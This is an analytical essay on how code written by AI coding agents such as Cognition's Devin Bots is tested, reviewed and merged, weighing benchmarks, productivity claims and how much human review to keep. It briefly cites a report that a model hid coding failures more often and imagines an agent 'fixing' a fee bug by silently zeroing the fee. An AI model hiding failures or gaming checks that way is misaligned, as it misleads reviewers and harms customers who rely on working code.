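The second delivery address feature, which Priya moved to "Ready" on Wednesday, goes through several checks before it reaches Android customers. The session that builds it tests its own code and records the app. CI runs, Devin Review checks the change, the session fixes what it can, and someone decides whether to merge. Cognition documents most of these steps for ordinary Devin sessions, and they probably apply to a Bot's sessions too.

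Suppose the port contains one mistake. Customers can now choose between two addresses at checkout, but the function that calculates the delivery fee still reads the first one. Delivery costs $5 in the city and $20 to a nearby island. If a customer's first address is in the city and they choose their second, on the island, they pay $5 and the company loses $15.

### The agent's own tests and recording

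The agent writes a test that saves a second address, chooses it at checkout and confirms that the order goes there. The test passes. A better test would also compare the fees, but an agent that had thought of the fee would already have changed the function. An agent's own tests can catch slips, such as a misspelled field name, but they rarely catch problems the agent didn't consider.

Hyrax (2026) explains in a blog post that FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark for coding agents, exposes empty tests by running the agent's tests on the original, faulty code. Tests that pass there can't be testing for the fault. A team can do the same with any bug fix. The method is less useful for a new feature, because almost any test of a second address will fail in an app that allows only one. For the port, a reviewer could ask the session to break the finished code on purpose, for example by sending every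 order to the first address, and see whether a test fails.

Devin also installs the app on the emulator and records itself placing an order. A reviewer can see in a minute whether the list of addresses works and looks right, which is hard to tell from the code. Cognition has doubled the resolution of these recordings so they stay sharp when zoomed in. The launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a testimonial that the model made Devin's test videos easier to follow. The video of this order shows the wrong fee, $5 for a delivery to the island, but only a reviewer who knows the island price will notice.

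A recording can also be out of date. If the session changes its code after making the video, the video doesn't show the version that would be merged, so the reviewer should check whether the code changed after the recording.

The agent's written summary needs similar caution. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news report that OpenAI's own tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen couldn't tell what OpenAI had compared it with, so the figure shows little about how often this happens. Still, rerunning the tests takes little effort and is safer than relying on the agent's claim that they passed.

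### CI and Devin Review

Wu told Shao that Bots run their code through the tests already in use, presumably the ones the customer's own engineers have to pass. These tests have an advantage over the tests a session writes itself, because other people or earlier sessions wrote them without this feature in mind. If the port stops customers with only one address from checking out, CI will probably catch it. But no existing test covers orders to a second address, since the Android app has never supported one.

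A program can pass all its tests and still have dozens of realistic bugs. For a benchmark of how well AI models find bugs, Huryn (2026) put 105 bugs into two working programs of about 28,000 and 60,000 lines. Most were real bugs that the projects had once fixed. The existing tests still passed. Because Huryn wanted them to pass, to avoid giving the models hints, his figures don't show how often tests miss bugs in general.

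Devin Review used to show that all checks had passed even when a required GitHub check hadn't yet reported a result. It now shows that check as pending.

Cognition's Devin Review tool reads pull requests and lists possible problems, which Cognition calls findings. It can flag untested code. In the port, it might flag that the checkout uses one address for the delivery and another for the fee.

Teams can have the review run when someone opens a pull request, when the pull request is marked ready, on every push of new code, or just once. Every push is the best choice for the Android Bot, because each repair adds code that an earlier review couldn't have covered. Teams can also write rules based on the author, the files or the size of the change. Exclusions override all other rules, so a company that excludes changes of under ten lines to save money will also leave a one-line change to the delivery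 fee unreviewed.

Devin Review may miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code, just as two Bots that use the same model may. Using a different model for the review helps, but two models can still make the same mistake if they lack the same information. If the island price exists only in a spreadsheet in the delivery department, neither model has a basis for flagging $5 as wrong.

A company can measure this itself with Huryn's method. It could put ten of its old bugs back into the app, each in a separate pull request that nobody will merge, and count how many Devin Review finds.

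### Repairs before a person sees the problem

In October 2026, Cognition changed Devin Review to send its findings first to the Devin session that opened the pull request, if that session is still running. Previously, Devin Review posted them immediately as comments on the pull request. The session fixes what it can if the "Auto-fix" setting is on, and otherwise only reports back. In the meantime, the pull request shows that Devin is addressing the findings. Devin Review then posts comments only for the problems the session couldn't fix, and a status comment lists the ones it fixed. Pull requests that no running session owns, such as those from human colleagues, still get all their comments immediately.

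This saves the reviewer from reading about problems that no longer exist. If Devin Review finds six problems in the port and the session fixes five, the reviewer has one comment to read instead of six. At two minutes per comment, that saves ten minutes, or 70 minutes a week if all seven ports are similar.

The reviewer can still find the other five in the status comment, which keeps its list when the session pushes more code. But a list of completed repairs is easy to skip, and a repair can be wrong. If one of the five was the delivery fee, the session might have fixed it properly by giving the function the chosen address. It might instead have made the two parts of the checkout agree by charging no fee whenever a customer chooses the second address. For anything that affects payments, the reviewer should open the original finding and check the repair. Devin Review keeps the finding and adds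 Devin's explanation as a reply.

The change can also hide a pattern. Five separate findings about addresses suggest that the agent misunderstood how the app stores them, and that the port may need a different design. A reviewer may realise this if all five appear as comments, but is more likely to ask for a small correction and merge if only the sixth problem is visible.

Teams that judge an agent's work by the number of review comments should also count the repaired findings, because the number of comments will have dropped in October even if the agent's first drafts were no better. Findings about code quality appear only on the Devin Review page, so someone who works only in GitHub may never see them.

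### Pull requests that fail only together

Suppose the session has now corrected the delivery fee. In the same week, another session ports a new offer from the iPhone app, free delivery within the city on orders over $50. That session started before the address port merged, when each customer had only one address, so its code checks whether that address is in the city. The offer port and the corrected address port are each correct on their own. They edit different files, and both pass CI and Devin Review.

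Once both changes merge, a customer whose first address is in the city can ship a $60 order to the island for free, even though neither session made a mistake when it wrote its code.

Some code hosts, including GitHub, offer a merge queue, which tests each pull request together with the ones ahead of it. This is better than testing each change against last week's code, but it catches the free island delivery error only if a test places such an order. That test may be missing, because the session that built the offer had no second address to test with and the session that built the second address had no information about the offer.

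Seven open ports form 21 pairs, too many for a person to examine one by one, but the ports in most pairs are unrelated. The Bot could list the customer data that each port reads or changes and flag pairs that share an item. Here, the delivery address would appear in both ports' lists. After the first port merges, the second session should update its code and go through Devin Review again, with the first port's description provided.

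### What maintainers accept

The maintainers of an open-source project look after it and decide which changes to accept. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with automatic grading. It used SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults that Kim and colleagues also used in their experiments. The benchmark normally counts a fault as fixed if the tests pass.

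In one study, four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and decided whether they would accept each one or ask for changes. For each request they didn't accept, they gave the main reason: the change didn't do its job, it broke other code, or the code was poor. Many of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them, or about 32. METR therefore reports the AI results relative to that 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its score is 50%.

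These decisions were hypothetical, and a maintainer may be stricter when nobody is waiting for the fix. Four people are also a small sample. But if experienced maintainers disagree with their own projects about a third of the time, one person's approval is a fairly unreliable check. For a change to how the Android app takes payments, the company might reasonably ask two people to review it independently.

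### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, tests whether an AI model can write changes that a maintainer would merge. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The tasks come from 55% more projects than those in the first version.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version gave an agent a copy of a project and one issue to resolve alone. It then checked the result using tests the agent hadn't seen and a list of criteria written by a maintainer. These covered whether the change worked, broke anything else, and followed the project's conventions.

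*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) classes some of the criteria as blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a solution that failed any one of them. Such a solution scores zero. Any other solution's score is the weighted total of its marks on all the criteria.

Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria and places more weight on thoroughness. If a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent should fix both. The delivery fee would be a good test of this, because the card for the port mentions the checkout screen but not the fee. The tasks are also larger, with model solutions that change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1.

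The scores for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from Anthropic's 9 November comparison, as reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The other scores come from Cognition.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – |
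| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% |

Carbon ran at medium effort, so it might do better at a higher setting. The table also leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November.

A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the solutions cleared every blocking criterion, because no solution can score more than 100%. The share is higher if those solutions lost marks elsewhere, so the score can differ from the share of changes that maintainers would merge. If the solutions that cleared them all averaged 80%, for instance, they made up about 61% of the total, and the other 39% had a fault that would have stopped a merge.

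Spending more doesn't necessarily improve results. According to Franzen, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" setting and $44.70 at "Max", but it scored lower at "Max" than at the cheaper "Xhigh" setting.

Cognition made this benchmark and sells Devin, so it has a reason to want a test that is hard for AI models, because low scores support Wu's argument that customers need a good product around the model. But Cognition's own SWE-2 came sixth of the eight models compared and lost more than half its previous score, which one wouldn't expect from a test designed to flatter the company. Models also have plenty of room to improve on a coding test from another company. The results published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB* include sudo L7, a set of 60 tasks in which agents must, among other things, recognise when technically correct code shouldn't be released, and the best score was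 50.6%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5.

FrontierCode scores a model's solution without the other steps that normally come before a merge. A Bot's session can also use the customer's skills, respond to failed CI checks and fix problems found by Devin Review, so its finished pull requests should be better than the scores suggest. Cognition hasn't shown how much better on this benchmark. A Bot also sends routine code to cheaper models, and the gap between Fable 5.2 and SWE-2 means the best score may not apply to every change. This evidence doesn't support letting a Bot merge everything without human review.

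### Whether to let agents merge

A company can still let a Bot merge some changes without approval. Wu told Shao he thinks the industry is moving toward "self-driving software," with people setting the goals. Customers control how quickly they move in that direction by deciding which changes need approval.

The best argument for automatic merging is that human attention is scarce and often poorly used. An engineer who needs 15 minutes to check each two-hour task can keep only eight agents busy. If half the tasks could merge without her, she could keep 16 busy, or spend twice as long on the changes that matter. By the seventh port of the week, she may be approving changes after a glance, which delays them without making them much safer. Human approval also doesn't guarantee good code. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition often found subtle faults in solutions taken from the original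 projects, and one of its agents found a security vulnerability in one.

Waiting to merge can also cause problems, because the longer a pull request stays open, the more the code around it changes and the more likely it is to conflict with something. Merging a change doesn't have to mean releasing it right away. If the company releases the Android app once a week, it can let safe changes merge every day and have a person test the combined app before customers get it. That person might find the free island delivery, which nobody could have found by reading either pull request alone.

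The main reason to keep a person involved is that people at the company know things the agents don't. Someone there knows what island deliveries cost, what the sales team promised a large customer, and that last year's attempt to simplify the checkout led to hundreds of complaints. Little of this is in the repository, so a person who asks "Why is it $5?" can catch a fault that passed every automatic check.

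Mistakes accumulate faster when changes are merged automatically. If a Bot misunderstands how addresses work, it may repeat the mistake in every port that uses them. A reviewer can catch the mistake in the first port. Without a reviewer, 20 changes might depend on it by the time anyone notices, and someone would have to correct them all. The company also needs at least one employee who understands the payment code well enough to repair it when Devin is unavailable.

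The second argument is stronger for changes that are hard to undo. Once customers have installed a faulty version of an Android app, the company can't take it back. It has to release another version and wait for people to update, and some won't for months. If a delivery fee is wrong, the company also has to refund customers or absorb the loss. A person should approve anything that affects payments, stored customer data or permissions. GitHub can enforce this by requiring approval from named people for changes to particular files.

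Spelling corrections, updated translations and new tests are better candidates for automatic merging, because they are easy to check and reverse. The company should still review all of them at first and record how often a reviewer finds a serious fault. Finding none in 50 changes of one type is encouraging but not proof, because even if 6% of such changes had a serious fault, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none among 50. After turning on automatic merging for that type, the company could have someone review every tenth change, and turn it off again if serious faults appear.

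## What the reported results show about the coordination bottleneck

Cognition reports much of its progress in merged pull requests, which makes it harder to tell whether Bots help an engineer who has to brief and check ten Devins. The number of merged pull requests also rises when a company lets more changes merge without a person's approval, even if its agents write no better code.

### 4.5 times as many merged pull requests per message

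According to Cognition, beta testers merged 4.5 times as many pull requests per message with Bots, presumably compared with ordinary Devin sessions. Of the company's figures, this one comes closest to measuring coordination, because each message takes a person's time and each merged pull request is work the project accepted. But the ratio doesn't show how many testers took part, how long the measurement period was, or whether the testers gave Bots the same kind of work as before. People trying a new product may well start with easy, repetitive jobs.

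Suppose a team used to get 4 merged pull requests from every 10 messages and now gets 18. If each message takes 3 minutes to write and each pull request takes 10 minutes to review, the team used to spend 70 minutes on 4 pull requests (30 writing and 40 reviewing), or 17.5 minutes each. It now spends 210 minutes on 18 (30 writing and 180 reviewing), or just under 12 minutes each. The team therefore merges 1.5 times as many pull requests in the same number of hours.

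The gain depends heavily on the length of a review:

| Review time for each pull request | Total time for each, before | Total time for each, after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 4.5 times |
| 2 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 10 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 11.7 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 15 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 16.7 minutes | 1.35 times |

Only a team that reviews nothing gets the full benefit. The gain is larger when messages take longer to write. With ten-minute messages and ten-minute reviews, for example, the team merges 2.25 times as many.

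The ratio can also rise without the agents doing any extra work. A Bot could submit the second delivery address as one pull request, or as five that cover the stored data, the profile screen, the checkout, the delivery fee and the tests. Customers get one feature either way, although splitting the change may be a good idea because smaller pull requests are easier to review.

Message count is also an imperfect measure of effort. When Priya moves a card to "Ready", an automation can start a session, and the merged port adds to the total although she typed nothing. A 200-word brief and a "yes" may each count as one message. Because Bots can start work from events and schedules, they could do better than ordinary sessions on this measure even if people spent just as long on the project.

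A customer could learn more by recording how many hours people spend on each accepted feature, including later repairs. Doing this for four weeks with ordinary Devin and four weeks with a Bot, on similar work, would give a rough comparison.

### Tenfold use and a 40-fold rise in output

Cognition told Shao that usage of Bots grew tenfold in two weeks across its early-access customers. Such growth is easier when usage starts low, and Shao doesn't report the starting level. For example, usage would grow tenfold if 30 companies each gave a Bot one small task at first and ten tasks two weeks later.

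"Usage" could mean sessions, active Bots or ACUs. Cognition used ACUs to chart Devin's growth in its September funding announcement. If it also used ACUs here, a Bot that repeats a failed attempt all night adds to the total just as a productive one does. Still, early customers apparently kept finding work for their Bots, which is modest evidence that the customers found them useful.

The third figure covers Cognition's own engineers. At an event in Tokyo on 24 November, the company said it had increased its merged pull requests 40-fold in a year, according to DeveloperZine's *「チームの限界を決めるのは、技術ではなく目標の大きさ」Cognition社内とみずほ証券、DeNAら日本企業のDevin活用* (2026). That is equivalent to doubling about every ten weeks. Almost all of that year came before the Bot launch, although Cognition's engineers may have used Bots earlier than customers did.

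The company also changed during that year, for example by buying the Interaction Company. As a hypothetical example, if its engineering staff doubled, the increase in pull requests per engineer would be 20-fold. If the average pull request also became half as large, the increase in code per engineer would be tenfold. A reader needs the actual staff numbers and pull request sizes to know how much more each engineer gets done.

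Cognition says Devin wrote 89% of the code its engineers committed, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. An agent from Windsurf, a coding startup that Cognition bought, wrote most of the rest. Cognition's engineers therefore write very little code by hand, but the percentage doesn't measure how much time they spend on briefs and reviews.

Pull requests are also multiplying outside Cognition. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, by GitHub's count, pull requests first drafted by an AI agent rose from 17% of the total in March to more than 40% in September. There were 110 million such pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. At that rate, they would increase 36-fold in a year, close to Cognition's 40-fold. Cognition counts only merged pull requests, but the similar pace suggests that its increase may owe more to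 the general spread of coding agents than to its own method of coordinating them.

In its December announcement, Cognition says daily merged Devin pull requests have risen 95% since September. Bots had been on sale for only 16 days, so ordinary Devin probably accounts for most of the increase. Over the same period, Cognition's annualised revenue grew about 56%, from nearly $900 million to over $1.4 billion. Pull requests may have grown faster than revenue because sessions became cheaper, pull requests became smaller, or both.

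### One person and 1,900 pull requests a week

Cognition's most extreme example is a beta tester who runs about 20 AI teammates on the mobile game Monster Walk and went from 50 to 1,900 pull requests a week. The tester is presumably Jenny Xu, chief executive of Talofa Games, which makes the game. Interviewed for *How Jenny Xu became an AI believer* (Takahashi, 2026), she described Talofa as a "one-woman team" and said she had used Devin to automate the entire company.

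Xu sold Talofa to Cognition and now leads Cognition's effort to recruit game developers, so she isn't an independent customer. She had been using Devin daily for only about four weeks when the interview appeared on 2 December, so her results can't show how the game's code will hold up over several months.

The agents could plausibly work at this rate on small changes. With 20 teammates, 1,900 pull requests a week is 95 each, or about one every hour and three-quarters if they work day and night.

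The person in charge would have to review a pull request every 76 seconds to get through 1,900 in a 40-hour week, which would leave no time for setting goals. In that time, she could read the title and a short description, see whether the tests passed and watch part of a recording. She might notice an obvious visual bug, such as a monster with no legs, but she probably couldn't work out whether a change to how the game counts steps would also give some players the wrong reward. At 15 minutes per pull request, reviewing would take 475 hours a week, enough work for about 12 full-time reviewers.

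One person can still check the game as a whole. Suppose she spends ten hours a week playing the latest version, ten reviewing 40 pull requests that affect purchases or players' data, and ten looking at 100 other pull requests for six minutes each. She has ten hours left to decide what the agents should do next. She has read only 140 pull requests, or about 7% of the total, and relies on automated tests, reviews by other agents and complaints from players for the rest.

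This may be a sensible way to run a small game, but it becomes riskier as the number of changes grows. If one change in 100 has a serious fault, 50 changes a week produce one such fault every two weeks, while 1,900 produce 19 every week. The share of faulty changes would have to fall 38-fold to keep the number of faults the same. The growth in pull requests also doesn't show how much the game improved. Xu could count new features and crashes, which players would notice.

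Public code on GitHub provides some evidence of how people handle pull requests from ordinary Devin. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, reports on its page *Devin* that people merged 70.4% of the 83,590 pull requests Devin opened over eight weeks in late summer and autumn 2026, before Bots launched. That is about 10,400 pull requests a week, so the Monster Walk tester's 1,900 would equal 18% of Devin's public output.

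In a sample of merged pull requests, 18.3% had a review by a person other than the author. The share was 51.6% in repositories that belonged to companies or had at least ten GitHub stars. These figures may understate how often people read the code, because the person who asked Devin for a change can inspect it without leaving a formal review.

Amplifying also measured how long 120 pull requests stayed open before someone merged them. The median was 23 minutes overall, about 20 minutes for those without a human review, and nearly two hours for those with one. Reviewed changes may have been larger or riskier, so review may not explain the whole difference. Only 45.8% of the sampled merged pull requests changed a test file.

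These counts leave out private repositories, where companies keep much of their code. Even so, many users seem to have avoided the review bottleneck without a coordinating agent, by merging Devin's work before anyone else looked at it.

### Citigroup and other customers of ordinary Devin

Citigroup's results also come from ordinary Devin. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, discussed them on 13 October, five weeks before Bots launched. Shao reports that 14,000 of the bank's engineers use Devin. Fraser said Devin had made in-house development more efficient, so Citigroup had brought work in-house and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year.

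Cognition describes this as a 30% saving driven by Devin and puts the return at more than 20 times. The bank's total costs fall by less than its vendor bill, because its own engineers now have to do some of the work. Suppose a bank pays $10 million for Devin and cuts its vendor spending by $200 million, but spends another $100 million on its own staff. The return is 20 times if the bank counts only the vendor savings, and ten times if it subtracts the extra staff spending. Cognition's figure could still represent a large gain, but it doesn't show how long engineers take to direct and check agents.

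Some customers give more direct estimates. Takahashi (2026), in *Cognition raises $3B at $78B valuation*, reprints a comment from an engineer at Mercor who calls a 10- to 15-fold increase in productivity "a lower bound". This is one person's impression of their own work, and it may leave out the time colleagues spend on reviews.

*Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Devin that investigates alerts and bug reports. At AngelList, it handled half of the incidents from start to finish and found the correct cause 3.5 times as often as the company's own tool. At RV Tech, a joint venture between Rivian and Volkswagen, Devin collects the logs and investigates first, then engineers review its analysis. One team there could move several engineers back to product work.

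Cognition chose these customers for a launch announcement, so they are probably among its successes. The RV Tech case is still useful because it shows how the engineers' work changed. They gave up the slow task of gathering evidence and kept the shorter task of judging the conclusion. Checking an investigation is often easier than doing it, since an engineer can look up the specific log entry that Devin cites to explain a fault.

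Large companies also have to coordinate the people who use agents. The day before Bots launched, *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* (Dina, 2026) quoted the consulting firm McKinsey as saying, "It's a completely different thing to scale it across 2,000 developers". The problem is real, although McKinsey benefits if companies think they need help. If 50 teams each set up a Bot, two Bots may work on the same fault or change a service that both teams use. Someone has to decide which team owns the service, just as someone had to settle the account record before ten agents could share it.

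In Japan, Cognition's revenue from enterprise licences grew about ninefold in a year, according to DeveloperZine. This shows strong demand for Devin, but it doesn't establish how well Bots coordinate agents, because customers can buy a product for many reasons and most of those sales came before Bots were available.

### Long runs by other agent teams

Other organisations have published results from agent teams that worked for a week or more. Two of the most impressive involved mathematics.

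*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The agents finished in 24 days, or about 625 pages a day. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

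*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar project with just one researcher in charge. Dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Comparable experiments exist in software, though with older models. In February 2026, Anthropic published Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a computer can run. It was about 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux operating system. The run cost just under $20,000.

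Carlini's agents had no coordinator. Each one claimed a task by adding a file to the shared repository, which worked well while there were many separate faults to fix. When the agents began compiling Linux, they all hit the same fault and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, while the compiler the agents were building compiled a random selection. The agents could then find and work on different faults in parallel.

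Cursor, which makes a coding tool that competes with Devin, used hundreds of agents to build an experimental web browser. According to Cursor's January 2026 post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week. In an earlier design, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through one shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because most of them were waiting. Cursor got better results when some agents planned the tasks and others carried them out.

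| Run | Agents | Duration | Human role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom Math | Dozens | 24 days | Staff directed the agents | Computer-checked classification of finite simple groups |
| Anthropic, Fermat | Dozens | 11 days | One researcher directed the agents | Computer-checked proof |
| Anthropic, compiler | 16 | About two weeks | One researcher designed the tests and the working method | Compiler that could build Linux |
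| Cursor, browser | Hundreds | About a week | Engineers set the goal and designed the agents' roles | Experimental browser |

These runs make it more believable that a Bot can keep many agents busy for weeks with little human help. They also fit the controlled comparisons of agents and teams, in which how the work was divided mattered more than the number of agents. But all three organisations had experts who understood both the task and the agents. An ordinary company may not have the time or knowledge to redesign its tests when 16 agents get stuck on the same fault.

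### Why proofs are easier to check than apps

In a computer-checked proof, agents write every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, whatever the agent intended. A person still has to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, but nobody has to read thousands of pages of proof to trust the result. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the final statement is short: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

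Formal mathematics is also easier to divide. A coordinator can write the exact statement of a smaller result, assign one agent to prove it, and let another agent use it immediately. The second agent doesn't need to know how the first will prove it. If a later change to a definition breaks the second agent's argument, the checker rejects that argument.

A proof with a wrong step fails its check, but the Android app still opens if the delivery fee is wrong. No agent can prove from the code what the company charges for an island delivery.

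The compiler falls between a proof and an app in how easily agents can check their work. Comparing its results with GCC's gave the agents a good way to find mistakes without asking Carlini. A monthly comparison of the Android and iPhone apps would work similarly, but it wouldn't cover Android-only features or show whether customers find the checkout confusing.

A correct proof also stays correct, but a good Android app may need changes next month because the company has raised its prices, a phone maker has changed its software or customers want something new. The teams in the table worked towards fixed goals for up to 24 days, so their results give little evidence about a Bot that has to keep up with changing goals.

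### Where the coordination work goes

Cognition's reply to the complaint that coordination has merely moved is, in effect, that the product is meant to move it. In an interview that Anthropic published, Wu says the aim is for people to work on "higher level decisions and trade-offs" without thinking about every detail of the code. Yan adds that he eventually wants Devin to receive much higher-level goals than an individual engineer would. Wu also told Digital Today that the company wants to help people make more software, not to get rid of developers.

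The reply is fair for much of the work. An engineer who no longer has to write ten briefs, remind agents about failed tests and pass messages between them is spared tedious work. Her time is better spent deciding whether correct payments matter more than a Friday release, which she knows more about than the agents do.

Review time is harder to reduce. The engineer with a queue of two-hour tasks spends 20 minutes on each, 15 of them checking code. Suppose a Bot cuts the other five minutes to one. She can then handle 30 tasks in an eight-hour day instead of 24. If better tests and automatic merging also cut her average review to five minutes, she can handle 80. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from reviewing less, which is worthwhile only if the changes she doesn't read are good enough. On FrontierCode 2.0, even the best model lost about half the marks.

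Bots also create some coordination work. Someone has to set their budgets, remove old permissions and notice when a Bot still sends questions to a colleague who has left the project. This may take an hour a week for a team with one Bot, but a team with 20 may need to make it part of somebody's job.

Faster coordination also helps only when there is enough worthwhile work to do. The headline of DeveloperZine's report from the Tokyo event includes the claim that a team is limited by the size of its goals, not by its technology. That idea is attractive for a company with years of postponed upgrades, because 80 finished tasks a day could clear the backlog. But the Android app needs only seven ports a week. Reviewing all seven at 15 minutes each takes 105 minutes, so the company would gain very little by approving them in 76 seconds.
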